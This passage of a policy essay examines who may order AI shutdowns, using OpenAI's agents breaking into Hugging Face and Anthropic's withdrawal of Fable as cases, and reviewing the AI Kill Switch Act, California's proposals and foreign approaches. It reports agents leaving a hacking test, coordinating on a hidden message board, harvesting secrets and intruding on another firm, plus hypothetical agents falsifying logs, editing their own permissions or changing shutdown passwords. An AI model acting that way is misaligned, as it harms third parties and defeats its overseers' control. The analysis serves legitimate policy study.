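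Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found that the effect depended on experience. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating the cost of a shutdown, especially since ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and few people had come to rely on it.

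The finding about circumvention is more useful. A national block leaves the model running, so anyone who appears to be in another country can still reach it. Nobody could get around Anthropic's withdrawal this way, because it applied worldwide. If the company had instead tried to obey the US order by blocking foreign internet addresses, many users abroad could have got around the block, and foreigners living in the United States would not have been blocked at all.

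### OpenAI's response to its own agents

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident Rep. Lieu later cited in support of his shutdown bill. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. The table shows what happened next.

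| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert led to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator-level control of a software server that the agents used | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' passwords |
| 7 July | The server was running again after repairs | Resumed its cyber security tests |
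| 11–13 July | It had not detected that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Continued testing |
| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Its agents were probably behind the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 23 July | Staff reported that everything using this family of models had stopped | Locked down the weights |
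| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | Stopped all training and inference for the main model and those derived from it |
| 29 July | One more saved version of a model was still running | Shut it down |

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents responsible were working on later runs. The decision to resume testing on 7 July mattered more. If OpenAI had kept its cyber security tests off until it understood what the earlier agents had been doing, the agents that broke in would not have been running.

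On 5 July, OpenAI shut down the damaged server, repaired the weaknesses it had found and carried on, much as a company would after an ordinary intrusion. That response is reasonable when the intruder is outside and the company can only block the way in, but these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which it could have stopped directly. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know how much the agents' messages to one another mattered, although some of their colleagues had seen the messages weeks earlier.

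On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems, and they had begun by 14:43. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have required a pause by 12:33. But OpenAI connected this alert to the hacking test only later, and until staff identify an activity, they can pause it only by stopping everything that might be responsible.

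OpenAI was also slow to connect its own agents with the break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had taken any of OpenAI's data. The two companies did not find out until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended, that they had been investigating the same stolen passwords.

The last entry in the table is a small example of the inventory problem. OpenAI owned all the machines and its staff were looking for every copy, yet a little-used version of the model ran for six days after they reported the whole family shut down. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version did any harm.

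OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It now plans to set severity levels at which staff must report an agent's behaviour to more senior people, and to specify who may pause a system and who approves its return. The reporting requirement would have helped most in June, when the people with the clearest warnings did not treat them as a reason to stop.

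### A broad stop and a late one

Anthropic's stop in 2026 interrupted a service that the company described as reaching hundreds of millions of people, while stopping OpenAI's test in June of that year would have delayed some internal research. Under the stopping threshold, Anthropic's stop therefore required much stronger evidence than OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's stop came about a day after Jassy's call, while OpenAI's came 22 days after the alert of 27 June.

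One possible reason is that neither decision-maker faced all the consequences of a mistake. The government did not lose customers when Fable went offline. OpenAI alone would have borne the losses from pausing its test, while much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face. If that is right, governments will tend to order stops too easily, and companies will tend to stop too late.

Two cases can't establish such a tendency, especially as both became public because something had gone wrong or provoked a dispute. If nothing had followed the alert of 27 June, few people outside OpenAI would have heard of it. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of similar alerts that its staff rightly dismissed, so readers can't tell from it whether the staff were careless or made a sensible judgement that turned out badly. Similarly, governments may have looked at other models and quietly decided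 not to act.

Two cases are also too few to show how reliably companies can carry out a shutdown. Anthropic appears to have stopped everything it meant to, but OpenAI missed one version of its model for several days. One miss in two attempts is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

Fable had been available for only three days, and its users could go back to the models they had used the week before, so its withdrawal does not show how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model people already depend on.

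## Who may order an AI shutdown, and on what evidence?

In June 2026, the US government had to use an export rule to stop Anthropic's models. On 23 July, Reps Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a dedicated shutdown power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. California, the European Union, other members of Congress and Anthropic have chosen or proposed different decision-makers and standards of evidence.

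### Who would have to be ready

The bill applies to companies that offer a powerful AI system through a hosted service or an API. A system counts as powerful if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

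Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing would fall outside the bill, however capable its model. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download would probably fall outside it too. Colgan and colleagues describe a case that shows another gap, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, while feeding the firm falsified logs. The firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The bill might cover the developer, but an order to the developer would achieve nothing because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent.

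The Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires new definitions of the covered companies and systems within 90 days and again every year. That flexibility is useful against unforeseen threats, but it also lets each administration change which companies it can shut down.

Every covered company would need to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

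The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear whether a company must also be able to stop training. OpenAI stopped both training and inference in July. The bill itself also does not require a company to show, before an emergency, that its mechanism works. Government auditors would check only after a shutdown order, once the company had confirmed that it had complied.

### What counts as an incident

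The Secretary could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires any damage.

| Kind of incident | Is damage necessary? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
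| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario") | No |
| The system does something unintended that causes harm | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |

Nobody can list every harm an AI system might do, but many of the worst would involve the system escaping human control, so a law for unknown threats can sensibly name the signs of escape instead. Interference with a shutdown is the closest thing general-purpose AI has to a rising pressure reading, because it could precede many different disasters.

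The bill's definition of an incident misses some kinds of danger. An obedient model that gives subtly wrong medical advice shows none of these signs, so officials would have to wait for ten deaths. Officials would also find none of the signs in a model that successfully hides its actions. The Secretary must revise the definitions of companies and systems every year, but the bill gives no such power over the definition of an incident, the part that an unfamiliar threat is most likely to make obsolete.

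The loss-of-control category, by contrast, is too broad. Its examples include a system that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. A coding agent that edits its own permissions file to finish a job faster would arguably qualify, even if no one was in danger. If small lapses like this are common, a Secretary who wanted to act against a company could usually find an incident. The bill sets no standard of proof for the finding. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.

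Some of the bill's supporters describe a different trigger. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". In the same release, Brad Carson, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act on a credible risk. But the bill's text mentions credible risk only where it sets out what companies must be ready to do. An official who had strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster, but none that an incident had already occurred, could not order anything under the bill.

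### Would the bill have covered the cases behind it?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems in both of the summer's shutdowns. On the text, neither case clearly qualifies.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could answer that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", and that the agents were still working on the test when they broke in. The sponsors plainly meant the bill to cover this case, but a judge might apply the exclusion as written.

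Some exclusion is reasonable because researchers deliberately give models the chance to resist shutdown, and a company would run fewer such tests if every alarming result could lead to an order. A better exclusion would cover only conduct that stays inside the test environment, and would lapse as soon as an agent reached someone else's computer.

Even with that change, a government order would probably have come too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due on 4 August. The break-in had ended on 13 July, and OpenAI had found and stopped the last copy of the model by 29 July. The government could have helped earlier only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the June warnings as an incident.

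The Anthropic case fits even less well. Researchers had found a way to make Fable help with hacking, but the model had not resisted shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody had shown $100 million of damage. The bypass would count as a loss of control only if a court accepted that obeying a cleverly worded request is the same as pursuing an unintended goal. The Commerce Department might therefore have used its export rule even if the bill had already been law.

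### Orders, appeals and fines

Once the Secretary has found an incident, the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of that incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and its records of what the system had been doing, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied.

The bill's proportionality requirement concerns only the incident. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when deciding which capabilities companies need, but the bill does not repeat that duty for issuing an order. An official would therefore have to consider the stopping rule's terms for the probability and size of the danger, but could leave out its term for the harm from stopping. That harm could be the largest term if hospitals rely on the model to operate.

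A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. That is reasonable, because a dangerous system could otherwise keep running during the dispute. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If June's 18-day shutdown had followed this procedure, Anthropic might have waited a week for the Secretary's reply, leaving a court 11 days to rule before the shutdown ended.

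Because the bill doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons, the 48-hour deadline might force the company to contest the order before learning what the evidence was. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for a restart. A company that repaired the fault on the tenth day would have no right to a fresh decision from the Secretary.

Fines could reach $20 million a day for breaking an order and $2 million for other breaches. The larger fine would ruin the smallest covered companies, which may earn less than $1.5 million a day from their AI systems. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in yearly revenue from AI systems takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it stop. The government could also ask a court to compel the company to comply.

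The bill went to a committee after its introduction and is not law. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats take the majority that month, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. That may help the bill because its lead sponsor is a Democrat, though it also has Republican support.

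### California's emergency power

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to build in shutdown capabilities before training a large model. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but stressed how hard it is to regulate on limited evidence. Two years later, after a summer of incidents, he issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

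California's September 2026 order told state agencies to develop recommendations with help from four outside experts, but it did not create a shutdown power. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists an emergency shut-off for the most advanced models among the ideas they were to consider, along with placing independent inspectors inside AI companies.

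Under recommendations released on 18 November, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators would still have to define an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input, even if no incident had occurred.

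Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system. This condition gives officials less opportunity to act on a whim and lets the company, which usually knows more about its model, choose a narrower measure. But someone has to decide when a slow response counts as refusal. More than five hours passed between the alert of 19 July and OpenAI's first stops, although nobody had refused to act. A law could give the company a short deadline, after which the state may act.

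SB 53, California's existing AI safety law, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's new recommendations would also shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. OpenAI's report on the break-in would then have been due on 22 July instead of 4 August, still after the attack but before OpenAI had stopped every copy.

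None of this is law yet. Legislators may propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could later override any law California passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US government wants a national law to displace the states' differing rules, though those rules already agree on several basics, including safety frameworks and risk assessments.

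### Regulators, courts and other governments

Three other proposals in Congress would give the decision to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The company would bear the burden of proof, and officials could keep a model off without waiting for an incident. But releases would routinely be delayed, and officials can only test for dangers they have thought of. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an unfamiliar danger sooner than an official waiting for a report. None of the three had become law by early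 December.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would set the hardest test. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The company had just been through a shutdown order itself, so it has an obvious interest in making such orders difficult.

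The phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" does not specify how probable the disaster must be. One judge might accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster tomorrow, while another might require that disaster be more likely than not. In the earlier example, a $500 million shutdown was worthwhile at a probability of just 1 per cent, so the stricter judge would refuse many worthwhile orders. The stricter standard suits only shutdowns that would themselves do great harm.

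The EU's AI Act separates the ability to halt an AI system from the power to order its restriction or withdrawal, which American debates tend to combine. The people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must be able to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. This rule was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. The rule does not automatically cover general-purpose models. For those, the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", and fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026. It can act without finding that an incident has occurred, so its power is broader than the one in Lieu's bill. But that power is part of a procedure for supervising products,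 which is not designed for decisions within hours.

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", and it is partly right as an argument against a British shutdown power. Ministers in London can't switch off a model in an American data centre, but they could order a provider to stop serving British hospitals or banks while engineers looked into a fault. In a statement his office published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

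| Approach | Who decides | What they must find | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | House bill |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency, not yet defined | Awaiting legislation |
| MONITOR Act | New federal regulator | Before release, that the model may be approved | Senate proposal |
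| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Draft under revision |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | In force |
| United Kingdom | No dedicated power | – | Government rejected a kill switch |

If several of these became law, the risks of missed emergencies and wrongful shutdowns would depend on whether one authority could act alone or several had to agree. Suppose two authorities each recognise 80 per cent of real emergencies in time, and each wrongly orders a shutdown once in 50 years. If either can act alone, at least one will respond to 96 per cent of emergencies, but a wrongful shutdown will happen about every 25 years. If both must agree, as when a government needs a court's approval, wrongful shutdowns nearly disappear, but they will respond to only 64 per cent of emergencies.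 These figures assume that the two make mistakes independently, but in practice their mistakes would tend to coincide because both would often rely on the same report from the same company.

### How much discretion to allow

Supporters of a broad power argue that officials can't list dangers nobody has imagined, and that an official bound by a list couldn't act against a disaster that wasn't on it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to settle the matter before a crisis forces it to. Without a law written for shutdowns, officials will improvise, as they did in June. A broad statute with a right of appeal may be less arbitrary than a strained reading of export rules.

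Critics worry about the same flexibility. Klaassen and Frazier call it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who would give the order and provides a range of answers on what would be shut off. Its broad definition of an incident leaves much of the decision about when a shutdown is justified to the Secretary's judgement.

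Critics can also point to how the present government has handled AI. When it acted against Anthropic, the two were already in court over military uses of the company's models. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was developing safety measures with AI companies in secret, and that lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". The government could use a shutdown power to threaten companies seeking federal contracts, even if no Secretary ever issued an order.

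Honest officials can also misjudge the evidence, and neither a broad standard nor a narrow one helps much if nobody involved can interpret it. An agency without specialists is more likely to mistake a narrow bypass for a universal one, and less able to contradict a company that plays down a real danger. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government urgently needs to rebuild its expertise.

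Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make a different objection in the Washington Examiner. They describe a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, and dismiss such stories as good science fiction but bad policy. The scenario is extreme, though they published it ten days after OpenAI had linked its own agents to a real break-in. They also overlook its practical lesson, that a company cannot rely on a shutdown mechanism if the AI system can change the passwords needed to use it. The bill requires a "technical capability" to stop a system but does not require that capability to be independent of the system.

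These positions are easier to reconcile if the permitted measures vary with the evidence. A law could let officials impose narrow, short restrictions, such as cutting a model's internet access for two days, on a general finding of serious risk. A full shutdown would require either a listed incident or a court's approval. Officials could then take some action against a danger nobody had listed, and a mistaken or malicious order would do limited damage.

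### Why companies might report less

Lieu's bill requires companies to report the same incidents that allow the government to order a shutdown, so a company that reports one gives the government grounds for an order.

Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $500 million and one report in 20 leads to one. Reporting then costs the company $25 million on average. If it stays silent for 30 days past the deadline, it risks a fine of up to $60 million. With a 20 per cent chance that the government finds out, silence costs at most $12 million on average. Even with the maximum fine, the government would have to catch more than about 42 per cent of such cases to make reporting cheaper. These figures are invented, and managers may report out of honesty or fear of scandal, but the company still has a financial incentive to stay silent. The same incentive discourages close monitoring, since a company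 that monitors its models less closely can avoid learning of incidents.

The threat of lawsuits adds to the problem. Lost Coast Outpost reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week the state published its recommendations.

The bill softens the incentive by keeping the information companies submit out of public records, reducing fines for those that disclose a violation voluntarily, and forgiving technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of finding them. Congress could go further by barring a full shutdown based solely on a prompt report, unless the danger is continuing. Auditors would help too, if they are really independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California's panel suggested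 that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of that pressure.

### Testing the safeguards

A time limit is the simplest way to keep a shutdown order from lasting longer than the evidence justifies, and Lieu's bill has none. The Senate's 2010 internet bill required renewal every 30 days, which is far too long for a service that millions of people use. The temporary restraining order used in US courts is a better model. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A shutdown order could last, say, three days on the government's word alone and longer only with a judge's approval.

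Letting a shutdown order expire is risky when the threat is unknown, because investigators may need weeks to find the fault and a deadline could put a dangerous model back online. The law could avoid this by replacing an expired order with narrower restrictions. The model might return only for approved users, or without internet access, until a court had heard the evidence for something stricter.

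Judges can check whether the government followed the law, but the strictness of their review depends on the standard they apply. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that the government could defend a drastic order by pointing to a minor lapse. A company's best argument rests on the word "proportionate", and that argument would be stronger if the Secretary also had to weigh the harm of a shutdown and explain why a narrower measure would not work. Review after the order suits a fast danger, but a slow one leaves time for approval beforehand, so a law could require officials to go to court first unless they certify that waiting even a day would be unsafe.

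Graduated orders reduce the damage of a wrong decision only if companies have built the narrow measures. If a provider can only withdraw a model from everyone, a Secretary who wants to restrict one dangerous ability has to order a full withdrawal or do nothing. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when it couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. Lieu's bill would have the Secretary consider requiring the narrow measures, but Congress could require them directly.

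California's panel would have developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut them down, which is better evidence than a promise. But a company's drill does not test the officials who would order the shutdown. They could practise on files from past incidents mixed with harmless ones, without knowing which are which. Even if they judged 60 harmless cases and never ordered a shutdown, their true rate of false alarms could be as high as 5 per cent. The exercise would be more useful for showing how long they take to decide and which evidence they ask for.

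Publishing the reasons for a shutdown order takes little effort and discourages orders that officials could not defend in public. The bill requires only a report to Congress, with no deadline. Publishing everything would sometimes be reckless, since a description of a working bypass would help attackers use it. But the government could immediately state what kind of incident it had found, which narrower measures it had rejected and, as Italy's regulator did with ChatGPT, what the company must do to have the order lifted. It could release the technical evidence after the repair.
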